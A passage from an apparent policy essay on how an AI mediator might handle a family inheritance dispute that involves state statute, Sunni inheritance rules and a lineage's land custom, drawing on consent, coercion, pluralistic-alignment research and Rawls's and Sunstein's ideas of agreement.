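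Martinez never consented to the ordinance, and the widow's son has not consented to the statute, but governments do not normally need each person's consent to each law. A mediator has no authority to impose a rule without consent. The decision in Martinez's case therefore gives an assistant a reason not to announce that the lineage's rule is invalid, but no reason to press the daughter to accept a rule or to hide from her that a court might help.

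### Who may state what a law is

The daughter can consent to a rule only if someone has described it to her correctly. The brother has a stake in his account of the custom, so the assistant should ask others to confirm it, including women of the lineage and people who gain nothing from the answer.

Religious scholars also have authority only among those who accept it. The Home Office panel found that a sharia council might have no standing outside its own community. In the Sunni tradition each mosque is independent, and a national board of councils set up in 2009 met only a few times. By contrast, the panel learned that Shia couples need a decision from a Grand Ayatollah or someone he has authorised, and that only one man in the two British Shia organisations it met had the authority to pronounce a divorce.

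Describing a rule is different from exercising a power under it. An assistant can report what a book says about *khula*, but it cannot grant a divorce. It also cannot allot a lineage's land, even if it describes the custom perfectly.

Even a well-meant referral can leave a client without advice she needs. According to the campaigners' open letter, the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors, once published guidance on sharia-compliant wills that advised solicitors to "ask an Imam". It withdrew the guidance after criticism. The advice was sensible for finding out what Islamic law requires, but a client also needs to know what she would lose and whether she has to follow that law, and an imam may be the wrong person to ask about either.

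If two qualified people disagree, the assistant should give the family both answers, with each person's name and position, and should not blend them or choose the one stated more confidently. It should also label the brother's account as his until someone else confirms it.

### Knowledge that some people may not share

When a community restricts who may hear its law, outsiders may doubt that the law exists. The best-known Australian dispute of this kind concerned a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. In the 1990s a group of Ngarrindjeri women opposed the bridge on the basis of sacred knowledge that only women could hear. Other Ngarrindjeri women said they knew of no such tradition. A royal commission concluded in 1995 that the opponents had invented it. In 2001, after the bridge had opened, a federal judge who had heard more evidence was not satisfied that they had invented it.

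The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) supports a people's authority over its own law. Article 5 recognises the right of Indigenous peoples to maintain and strengthen their legal and other institutions, while still taking part in the life of the state if they choose. Article 34 covers their customs, procedures and, where they exist, legal systems, "in accordance with international human rights standards". A community could therefore cite the Declaration against a company that published its own version of the community's law. If a custom excluded the daughter because she was a woman, she could challenge it using Article 34's reference to human rights standards.

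The Declaration is not a treaty, and states give it different legal effect. A British Columbia statute requires the province to make its laws consistent with the Declaration, as the British Columbia Law Institute explains. The Declaration also does not define "Indigenous peoples", so the brother's lineage might not be covered.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles for data in 2019. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under the principles, communities should benefit from data about them and control how others use it. Those who work with the data should be accountable to the community and put its rights and wellbeing first. The Alliance wrote the principles partly in response to an older set, FAIR, which encourages researchers to make data easy to find and reuse.

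Chatbot developers usually ask one user, through the terms of service, for permission to store a conversation. If the brother types in an elder's explanation of a sacred site, his permission isn't enough under the CARE principles, because the knowledge is not his alone. The assistant should tell him not to enter restricted material. It could ask only for the practical result, such as "nobody may build on the eastern half", and for the name of someone entitled to confirm it. The developer should keep such conversations out of training data unless the community agrees.

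The widow therefore faces a rule whose reasons she cannot examine. The Hindmarsh Island dispute shows that she might doubt it in good faith and still be wrong. She and the elders could choose someone they all trust and whom the custom allows to hear the reasons. That person could tell her whether the restriction is genuine without explaining it. If nobody qualifies, the assistant should describe the claim as unproven rather than false.

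### What an assistant can learn from text

Text can give the assistant good evidence of some kinds of misunderstanding and pressure. The assistant can ask the daughter to explain in her own words what each law would give her, and her answer will show whether she has understood. It can also notice an open threat, a drop in her request from 80,000 in private to 70,000 once her brother joined, or her silence whenever a question is addressed to her.

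The AI mediator cannot see who is holding her phone or standing beside her, or tell whether she means it when she says "I'm happy with that." Her brother might later read even a private conversation, so asking her directly whether she is afraid of him could put her in danger.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who accept the smaller of two shares, 100 do so under threat. A detector correctly flags 80 of those 100 but also wrongly flags 90 of the other 900.

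| | Under threat | Not under threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |

These figures are invented, and the detector may be better than any real one. Still, more than half of the people it flags are under no threat, and treating them as victims would be the mistake Parekh warned about. It also misses 20 people who need help. An assistant should therefore never tell a family that it has checked for coercion and found none.

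An AI mediator can offer everyone the same protections, so that offering them doesn't reveal a suspicion that someone is being pressured. Each person could have a private conversation, a list of independent advisers and time to reconsider. The Home Office panel did something similar when it let witnesses speak without its religious advisers in the room.

### Matters for a person or a court

Some disputes, most clearly those involving violence, need someone who can investigate, protect people or make a binding order. Krieger (2002), in *The Dangers of Mediation in Domestic Violence Cases*, argues that compulsory mediation cannot correct the imbalance of power in an abusive relationship and makes violence a private matter again. According to StopVAW, a website on violence against women, even human mediators may lack the training to recognise abuse. In England, people must usually attend a meeting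 about mediation before they start certain family cases, but according to the Home Office review there is an exemption for domestic violence. An assistant that learns of violence should stop mediating and give the person at risk a safe way to reach a specialist service, without telling the other parties why it stopped.

Children cannot give the consent that mediation requires. If the daughter were 12, neither her silence nor her "yes" could reduce her share. Her brother could not agree for her, because he would gain whatever she gave up. A court or an independent guardian would have to decide. The English family arbitration scheme that the review describes covers some disputes over where children live, but leaves child protection and relocation abroad to the courts.

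People who are absent cannot consent either. Besides the lineage's cousins, there may be claimants whom nobody has mentioned. Suppose the dead man had married a second woman in a religious ceremony that the state did not recognise. Under the Sunni rules the two widows would share the eighth, so each would receive 15,000 of the 30,000. Under the statute the second widow might receive nothing. The four people in the conversation could all have reasons not to mention her.

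| Matter | Why the family's agreement is not enough | Who should deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Violence or threats | The person at risk may agree in order to stay safe | A specialist service, the police or a court |
| A child's share or care | A child cannot consent, and relatives may have a conflict of interest | A court or an independent guardian |
| An absent heir or the lineage's land | The people present cannot give away what belongs to others | The absent people or their representatives, or a court |
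| Whether a marriage or divorce is valid | Other people and the state rely on the answer | A court for state law, and a recognised authority for religious law |

An assistant can still help with these matters by explaining how to apply to a court, preparing a list of relatives or drafting questions for the elders. Before it drafts any settlement, it should ask each person separately whether anyone else might have a claim.

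## Which system an AI mediator should put first

Even if the assistant has found everyone with a claim and nobody is under threat, it still faces three conflicting laws. It could put state law first, apply whatever law the parties choose together, or show the rival answers side by side. It could also look for terms that everyone can accept for different reasons, or refer the family to people with authority to decide. Each approach suits only some of the family's questions.

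### State law first

The argument for putting state law first starts with how governments make it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of proposals to design AI systems around legal rules, methods and structures, compares law with the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. Democratic legislatures make law in public, voters can change it, and officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. Companies mostly write their documents themselves, with little outside scrutiny. By this reasoning, a company whose chatbot ranked a statute below a lineage's custom would be putting its own judgment above a parliament's.

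The argument is narrower than it seems because Kolt and colleagues write mainly about what an AI system itself does. In their examples, a legally aligned system does not lie when it advertises a product or copy protected material when it builds a website. An assistant could obey every rule of that kind and still explain the Sunni shares before the statutory ones. The statute lets heirs give their money away, so the assistant could also help them depart from the statutory shares without breaking the law.

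Kolt and colleagues also leave open whose law a system should follow, and ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose. Their options include the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. Every option is the law of a place with a government, so the list would help a mediator choose between two countries' statutes but not between a statute and a lineage's rules.

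The brother can object that public lawmaking gives a state little authority over people the state excluded from the process. Kolt and colleagues raise a similar problem with tax laws that harm a minority too weak to change them democratically. As one response, they consider holding AI systems to international human rights where domestic law violates those rights. But they also warn that systems that pick and choose among laws could weaken the rule of law.

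Despite the objection, state law can still take priority in a narrower sense. The assistant should tell everyone what a court would probably do and should not draft terms that the state prohibits, such as a transfer that hides money from a creditor. Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a "lower bound" for AI conduct, since law does not cover many moral questions. An assistant can respect that minimum without telling the son that the statute outranks the Qur'an.

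### The law the parties choose together

If the widow, the son and the daughter all ask for a division under the Sunni rules, the assistant imposes nothing on them by applying those rules. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for this approach. It argues that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated, rather than developers trying to add up everyone's preferences and satisfy the total. A family could do this on a small scale by agreeing at the start which rules its mediator will use.

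A model would then have to apply the chosen law faithfully. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call this ability steerable pluralism. A steerable model gives answers that follow from a specified perspective, such as a school of philosophy or a community's values. They warn that defining a perspective too broadly can hide differences among the people who hold it. "Islamic law" would be too broad for a question on which the four schools disagree, so the family would have to name a school.

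But this family came for help because it could not agree on a law. A vote would not solve this, because the son does not think a majority vote by his mother and sister can override a verse of scripture. Even a unanimous choice by the four of them would leave out the lineage's other members, who may have rights in the plot.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether a contract is enforceable without saying where. A model could guess from clues such as the user's location, earlier messages and language, but the paper says an explicit question is best. Such clues would work even less well in the widow's case, because her location might identify the statute but not her husband's madhhab or how he got the plot.

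Joint choice is more useful if the family makes it one issue at a time. The widow and her son could agree that state law decides whether she was married, or that a particular scholar will state the Sunni shares, even if they still disagree about who should have the money. Before agreeing, each person should see what they would lose by the choice.

### Rival answers side by side

An assistant that ranks nothing could give the daughter both figures, 80,000 and 70,000. Sorensen and colleagues call a model that answers in this way Overton-pluralistic. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Designers may exclude some answers on other grounds,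 such as safety. If W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to a question x, an Overton-pluralistic model M gives the whole set:

M(x) = W(x)

Their argument is that a model which picks one reasonable answer may pick it arbitrarily or out of bias, while several answers encourage people to deliberate. But a model can also appear pluralistic by inventing views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs two measures:

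- coverage = supported views in the reply ÷ all supported views
- validity = supported views in the reply ÷ all views in the reply

If the daughter asks for her share of the savings, two answers have support. The last reply in the table also lists 105,000, which wrongly gives her the same share as her brother, and 120,000, which would be right only if she had no brother.

| Figures in the reply | Coverage | Validity |
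|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 50% | 100% |
| 80,000 and 70,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 80,000, 70,000, 105,000 and 120,000 | 100% | 50% |

If the first reply does not name the statute, it is a silent default. It is still perfectly valid, so a test that looked only for unsupported answers would miss it.

Someone still has to decide which answers have support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers and setting a minimum level of agreement. That method could exclude the brother's law. If his lineage has 400 members in a country of 10 million, its rule would fail almost any threshold even if every member accepted it, because they make up only 0.004% of the population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* offers a way around this by letting the set of supported views vary with the group. For a question about the lineage's rule, the relevant group is the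 lineage. Developers would then have to decide which groups to consult, which a poll threshold could not settle.

The approach can also create false balance, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. Listing only the figures 80,000 and 70,000 implies that the daughter can choose freely between two equal claims, although a court may enforce only one of them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. In this dispute the assistant should also say what kind of support it is, because a single confidence score would hide the differences between a court's likely judgment, the agreement of four schools of law and an uncle's unconfirmed account.

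Building such a model seems feasible. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to give several perspectives. It contrasts this with Modular Pluralism, an earlier design in which a main model works with separate models for different communities and another model summarises the results. Modular Pluralism is slower and more complex, but it might suit legal pluralism better because scholars of one law could inspect and correct the model for that law without changing the others.

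### Saying that the law does not settle the question

Surveys can show what people think, but they may not settle a legal question. *When AI Should Refuse to Decide* (Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga, 2026) uses the term "formal irresolution" for a system's ability to recognise that a question remains open and say so. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary uncertainty. A model that does not know the statute could learn it from more data, but the statute and the Sunni rules would still give the widow different shares.

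Their example comes from treaties on marine life. A research group collects genetic material from a country's coastal waters and from the high seas, using an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge. A company later turns the resulting data into a product. Nanda and colleagues want a system to choose among three kinds of output:

- **A settled answer**, where the rules clearly support one conclusion. The high-seas treaty plainly requires countries to give notice before anyone collects material.
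- **Competing obligations**, where rules point in different directions. Another treaty requires benefits to go to the community whose knowledge the researchers used, but its scope excludes knowledge about high-seas resources. The high-seas treaty leaves the relationship between the two unresolved.
- **An admission of incompleteness**, where the system may have missed relevant rules.

The family's questions divide in the same way. The statutory shares are settled if the marriage is valid. The question of who should receive the savings involves competing obligations. The assistant has only the brother's account of the plot, so it should admit that its information is incomplete.

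Nanda and colleagues base their case for the third output on a search experiment. Experts annotated 377 provisions from three treaties, recording in Hohfeld's terms who owed what to whom. Four language models then searched these for provisions relevant to 15 legal questions. About 77% of the provisions the best model returned were relevant, but it found only 53% of the relevant ones. It tended to miss duties that depended on conditions or involved several parties. The experiment shows why a warning about gaps is necessary, but it did not test whether people make better decisions when they receive the three outputs.

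A system cannot measure its own recall without an expert's list of correct answers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it check cross-references instead. If one provision mentions another, the system can confirm that it has found both. Oral custom has no cross-references, so the nearest equivalent would be to ask each elder who else the family should hear from.

Side-by-side answers and admissions of doubt share a practical weakness. The widow has rent to pay, and a careful account of why the law is unsettled may leave her no better off, while a son with more savings can wait longer. Nanda and colleagues can reply that the choice belongs to the people entitled to make it, and that hiding it from them would not make it any easier. That is a persuasive reason for honesty, but the heirs, who are entitled to divide the savings, still need help doing so.

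### Agreeing on terms but not on reasons

The political philosopher John Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, asked how a democracy could stay stable when its citizens hold incompatible religious and moral views. He answered that they might all support the same principles of justice for their main political institutions, each for their own reasons. In his example, one citizen belongs to a faith that teaches toleration, another follows a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's, and a third finds the political principles convincing without any wider doctrine.

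Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, such as a treaty that two hostile states keep only as long as it benefits both. His test was whether each side would still support the arrangement after becoming dominant. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe would have failed it. Both thought rulers had a duty to suppress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration once dominant.

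*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) applies Rawls's idea to choosing principles for AI. People can keep their different values because they only have to agree on those principles. This approach could help settle general rules for AI mediators, such as requiring them to name the law they apply. It is less helpful for resolving a particular dispute, such as how to divide 240,000 among three heirs.

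The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work is more useful for that. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) noted that Rawls was more interested in people who disagree about particular cases but agree on abstract principles. Sunstein was interested in the reverse, which he called an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, people may agree to protect an endangered species even though one of them values nature for its own sake and another hopes for new medicines.

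Sunstein (1995) explains in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. One of his examples is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Some people wanted it to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, and others wanted it to set whatever sentences would best deter crime. The seven members could not agree on a ranking and lacked the evidence to base detailed sentences on deterrence, so they started from average past sentences. A mediator can likewise move from "Whose law governs?" to "How much will you need until you find work?"

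Under an agreement of this kind, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", in Sunstein's words, because nobody has ruled against their deepest beliefs. The son can give up money without conceding that parliament may rewrite the Qur'an.

Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, proposes applying the idea to training AI models. People would say which principles they favour, then judge concrete cases that a model had generated from those principles. Researchers could look for cases that people decide alike despite their different principles, and train models on them. Caputo says the method still needs testing, and he expects difficulty with disputes that are really about higher values, as this one partly is.

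People can agree on bad terms, and Sunstein accepts that their agreement may rest on ignorance, confusion or prejudice. The consent conditions deal with some of that risk. Islamic law raises a harder problem for this approach, because a person's reasons may matter as well as the terms. In *Can the Heirs Agree to Split the Inheritance in a Way Different*, the Muslim scholar Awad says heirs may depart from the Qur'anic shares by mutual consent. But they must believe that God's division is the most just, and they may not depart from it because they think it unfair or out of date.

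Under that opinion, the son may give his mother money out of kindness, but not because he has come to think the statute fairer. If the widow is a Muslim, the same condition applies to her, and her reliance on the statute may suggest that she does not meet it. Rashba similarly let people use a foreign rule for convenience but not out of deference to its source. Leaving the parties' reasons out of an agreement therefore does not ensure that those reasons are acceptable under every party's law.

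The assistant can tell the son and his mother about the condition and suggest that each ask a scholar they trust, without examining anyone's conscience itself. It can also leave out of the settlement any reason that one of them could not accept. For example, "The son gives his mother 30,000" is better than "the parties agree that equal shares are fairer".

Rawls's test of stability is useful here too. Suppose that a month after the family signs, the country's highest court rules that Islamic law governs Muslims' estates. A son who gave his mother money out of kindness would let her keep it, but a son who paid only to avoid a lawsuit would want it back. An agreement made only to avoid a lawsuit is a modus vivendi. It may still be worth making, but the parties can't rely on goodwill to maintain it, so the assistant should suggest prompt payment and clear terms on when the settlement becomes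 final.

### Declining and referring

An assistant could also refuse to say who should inherit and instead send the family to a judge, a religious scholar and the elders. They have authority that software lacks, and they can be held responsible for their mistakes.

The case for referral is strongest where an answer depends on the exact wording of a doctrine. Elmahjub and colleagues tested nine models on Islamic law and found that they did worst on moderately difficult tasks that required recalling a specific rule from a text. Accuracy on these tasks was often between about 9% and 47%. It was between 47% and 82% on more complex reasoning, because a model could rely on general patterns of argument. The researchers concluded that none of the models knew enough Islamic law for reliable use. Newer models may know more, but accuracy alone would not give them the authority of a scholar or an elder.

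But an assistant can rank the laws through its referrals, just as it can through its answers. It puts the statute first if it sends everyone to the state court, and favours the brother if it sends everyone to the elders. A referral may also be useless if the widow cannot afford a lawyer or the elders refuse to hear her.

These drawbacks are smaller if the assistant refers one question at a time and keeps helping with the rest. The question can be narrow. Singapore's Syariah Court, for example, issues a certificate that lists a dead Muslim's heirs and their shares, based on facts the applicant supplies, without hearing evidence or deciding disputed facts. A certificate like that would give the son an official statement of the Sunni shares without requiring his uncle to accept that the plot was part of the estate.

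### One approach for each question

The five approaches compete only if the assistant has to use the same one throughout.

| Question | Approach |
|---|---|
| What would a court enforce, and what does the state prohibit? | State law first |
| Which rules will the heirs use on an issue they are free to settle? | Their joint choice |
| What does each law provide? | Answers side by side, with doubts and gaps stated |
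| How will the heirs divide the savings? | Agreement on terms |
| Who may dispose of the plot? | Referral to the elders and, if they and the heirs disagree, a court |

The second question still involves ranking the laws, because they differ on what people are free to settle. To be cautious, the assistant could treat an issue as open to agreement only if every law that a party relies on allows it. The savings would then be open to agreement, because both the statute and the Sunni rules let adult heirs give money away and the custom does not cover it. The plot would not be, because the custom does not let these four people dispose of it.

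That rule favours whoever cites the strictest law, and the brother could use it to block any discussion of the land. His veto should therefore cover only what the assistant drafts. The widow can still take her claim to court, and the assistant should tell her how. The rule is defensible with that limit, because a mediator that cannot impose a settlement loses little by refusing to draft one that a party believes is void.

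### The family's dispute, step by step

The assistant begins by asking each person which rules should decide the matter and who could explain them. The widow names the statute and a local lawyer. The son names the Sunni rules and a scholar of the Shafi'i school. The brother names the lineage's practice, the lineage head and two elders. The assistant asks him to add a woman of the lineage and someone with no stake in the plot. The daughter says she isn't sure. The assistant also asks what country they live in and how the widow married, because it can't say anything reliable about the statute without knowing both.

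It then writes down what each law provides and how far each answer reaches:

- The statute gives the widow, the son and the daughter 80,000 each if the state recognises the marriage. It divides only what the dead man owned.
- The Sunni rules give them 30,000, 140,000 and 70,000, after any debts and bequests. They too divide only what he owned.
- The brother says that the lineage's rules forbid the sale or division of the plot. Nobody has confirmed this yet, and the rules make no claim on the savings.

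Each party can correct the statement of their own law before the others rely on it.

Next, the assistant separates the question of who owned the plot from that of shares. The son says his father bought it, while the brother says the lineage allotted it to him. Neither has a document. The assistant explains that an heir's fraction of the plot means nothing until someone settles who owned it, and moves the plot to a separate list. Otherwise the family might spend hours arguing over a third or an eighth of a plot the man may never have owned.

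The assistant gives everyone the same account of enforcement. It says a court would probably apply the statute to the savings, a lawsuit would cost money, and there may be a deadline for claims. The assistant calls this a prediction and suggests the family check it with a local lawyer, since the estimate will affect what everyone is willing to accept. It adds that a judgment would not make the neighbours cooperate with whoever farms the plot.

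The assistant then offers each person a private conversation. In hers, the daughter correctly explains both of her possible shares in her own words. She says she has a job and a home of her own, shares her father's faith and wants 70,000. The assistant asks whether she would like time to think or an independent adviser, and what it may tell the others. She lets it tell them the figure but not her reasons.

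Awad's conditions for a valid division support this step from within Islamic law. He requires heirs to be sane, mature adults who give informed consent, free from coercion, deception or even embarrassment. Consent that depends on another person's approval does not count. In the Shafi'i school, maturity also includes religious uprightness and responsibility with money. A son who wanted a religiously valid settlement would therefore have his own reason to want his sister to speak freely.

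### A settlement and three checks

After some discussion, the heirs agree on 60,000 for the widow, 110,000 for the son and 70,000 for the daughter.

| | Agreed | Starting from the statute | Starting from the Sunni rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widow | 60,000 | 80,000 − 20,000 | 30,000 + 30,000 |
| Son | 110,000 | 80,000 + 30,000 | 140,000 − 30,000 |
| Daughter | 70,000 | 80,000 − 10,000 | 70,000 |
| Total | 240,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |

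Under the stipulated statute, which allows such gifts, the widow gives her son 20,000 and the daughter gives him 10,000. A lawyer should check what form the gifts must take. Courts may then treat the settlement as an ordinary contract. According to a summary of *Farah Waheeda binti Adnan v Asfarani binti Arshad*, a Malaysian civil court held that it could hear a dispute over an heirs' settlement because the case was about interpreting a contract rather than determining Islamic inheritance. The claimants wanted a share of two properties that the agreement had allegedly left out. The family should therefore list everything its settlement covers and everything it does not.

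Under the Sunni rules, the son gives his mother 30,000 and his sister receives exactly her Qur'anic share. Scholars discuss more than one way to do this. *The Mechanism of Application for Takharuj in Distribution of Small Heirloom Estate*, a Malaysian study, describes one of them, *takharuj*, as a practice within Islamic inheritance law in which an heir gives up all or part of a share to the other heirs, with or without payment, if everyone involved consents. An Indonesian study, *Ishlah dalam takharuj menurut hanafiyah versus ishlah dalam kompilasi hukum islam*, reports that scholars outside the Hanafi school did not practise it because they saw weaknesses in it.

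Since the son follows the Shafi'i school, it would be safer for each heir to take the Sunni share first and for him to make a gift afterwards. His scholar can confirm the details. Official practice elsewhere allows heirs to change how Islamic shares are divided. *Faraid*, an online guide by Singapore's Islamic religious council (Muis), describes a deed that an heir can use to redirect a share to someone else. Article 183 of Indonesia's Compilation of Islamic Law lets heirs agree on a different division once each knows their own share. *Proses Pembagian Warisan Perspektif Hukum Islam dan Kompilasi Hukum Islam* (Putro and Wibowo, 2024) describes an Indonesian community that accepts such compromises if everyone agrees without coercion.

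The lineage's rules don't cover the savings, so the settlement only has to leave the status of the plot unchanged. Under it, the plot is not transferred, the question of who owned it is not decided, and the heirs keep any claims they have. The brother promises to ask the elders by a fixed date whether the widow may go on living there, but he can't promise what they will answer. If they refuse, she can still go to court over the land, so the assistant should find out whether a deadline might expire while she waits.

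If the daughter had asked for 80,000, her mother and brother would have had 10,000 less to divide, so her choice made their agreement easier. The assistant has no evidence that she is under pressure, but their gain is a warning sign and a reason to give her a real chance to change her mind before the settlement becomes final.

Finally, the assistant records what the family still disputes. The widow and the son have not agreed whose law should govern the savings. Nobody has established who owned the plot, or whether the ban on sales also covers leases and the widow's home. The assistant also records who gave each account of the custom, when, and who has confirmed it. A later reader is then less likely to mistake the brother's description for a code, or the son's gift for an admission that the statute was right.

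### How well supported the steps are

Legal practice supports several of these steps better than experiments with AI do.

| Step | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which law each person relies on | Wang and Suresh found that models often assume one country's law, but did not test the effect of asking users | Partly supported |
| State how far each answer reaches | Nanda and colleagues found that models miss relevant rules, but did not test their three outputs on users | Mostly a proposal |
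| Separate ownership from shares | Courts classify issues before choosing a law, and the Syariah Court certifies shares without deciding facts | Established in law, untested for AI mediators |
| Explain enforcement | Mnookin and Kornhauser's bargaining model predicts that it will affect offers | Supported by theory |
| Speak to each person alone | Yang and Nyarko's private AI interviews improved deals over web addresses, where family pressure played no part | Partly supported |
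| Seek terms valid under each law | Awad and Muis describe ways to depart from the Islamic shares | Supported for the savings, dependent on the elders for the plot |
| Record what remains disputed | No direct evidence | A proposal |

No published experiment appears to have tested the whole sequence. Kolt and colleagues list a related task among those that current evaluations generally do not measure: helping several parties negotiate a settlement that a judge must approve. The steps may also work less well together than separately. Seven rounds of questions could exhaust a grieving family, who may then sign anything to end the conversation.

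### A debt that leaves no valid settlement

In a second version of the case, the dead man had borrowed 300,000 from a bank and pledged the plot as security. A court has ruled that he owned the plot, and the bank wants its money.

State law and the Sunni rules both require debts to be paid before heirs inherit. The savings cover 240,000 of the loan, which leaves 60,000 unpaid and nothing for the widow or the children to inherit. With no shares to give one another, they can no longer reconcile the two laws through gifts. The court orders the sale of the plot to pay the rest of the loan, but the lineage's rules forbid the sale.

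The conflict would disappear if the lineage raised 60,000 to pay the bank, or if the bank cancelled the balance. If nobody has the money and the bank refuses to cancel the debt or wait, no agreement can satisfy both the court's order and the custom. The four relatives cannot choose a different law together, because their choice would not bind the bank.

The assistant should tell them this plainly. It should say that a sale is likely because the state can enforce its order, and that this power does not prove the lineage was wrong about its own law. It can help the brother find a lawyer before the appeal deadline and help the widow look for housing. It can also ask the elders whether their rules would let a relative buy the plot at the sale, although the answer may be no. It should not press the brother to consent to the sale in writing to get a complete agreement. If the sale goes ahead, the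 record should show that a court ordered it and that he did not agree.
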